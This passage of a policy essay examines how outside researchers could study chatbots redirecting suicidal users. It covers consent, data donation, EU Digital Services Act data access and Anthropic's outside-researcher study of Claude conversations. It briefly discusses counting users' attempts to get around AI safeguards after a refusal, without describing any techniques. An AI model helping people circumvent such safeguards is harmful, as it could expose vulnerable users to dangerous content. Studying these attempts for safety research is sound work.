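The Dutch researchers obtained approval from a medical ethics committee, asked participants for consent and did not record their IP addresses. A consent form would be an unwelcome interruption for someone who has just told an assistant that they want to die, so the company could instead ask all users in advance, in the settings, whether they would take part in safety research. Users who agreed might differ from those who didn't, but the comparison would still be fair because both groups in the trial would be drawn from those who agreed.

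With users' permission, researchers could also study their activity across several companies' services. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American digital rights group CDT, recommends that AI companies build tools for users to donate their data to research. If someone donated their history from two chatbots and a search engine, researchers could detect displacement, where a user redirected by one service takes the same request to another. None of the three companies could see this alone.

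### Can outsiders check the results?

AI companies publish reports on how people use their products, but in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". A company that tests its own safeguards also has a reason to publish only the trials that went well.

European law may help. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to public security and users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

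Vetted researchers can request unpublished data to study such risks and how well a company's safeguards work. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. For ChatGPT, the Irish regulator decides whether to pass on a request, normally within 80 working days (about four months).

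The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and lists the results of A/B tests among the data researchers can request. If OpenAI has compared two ways of offering a helpline, researchers could ask for the results. A company cannot automatically refuse on commercial grounds, though it may be able to insist on tighter security. But it can object that the data do not exist, and researchers cannot use the procedure to order a new experiment.

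It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on its search function, while much of ChatGPT's use involves no web search. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for redirection because a conversation about suicide may never involve a search.

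Access may be slow even where the law is clear. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot of the access process, reports that significant barriers remain in practice. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

Companies can also voluntarily let outside researchers study their data. In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and they saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the teams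 could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

This is a promising model, but a redirection trial would need several changes. If OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning applied to individual conversations, a random sample of 250,000 would include only about 375 that involved such planning, so researchers would have to select the relevant conversations. They would also need to link each user's later conversations to the first. Someone would have to check a sample of Claude's classifications against the original text, because Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories and that the errors were hard to catch.

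Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5 per cent of the data in each study. A redirection trial would have to count attempts to get around safeguards, since they are among the most important things people do after a refusal. Researchers could publish the frequency of these attempts without describing the techniques.
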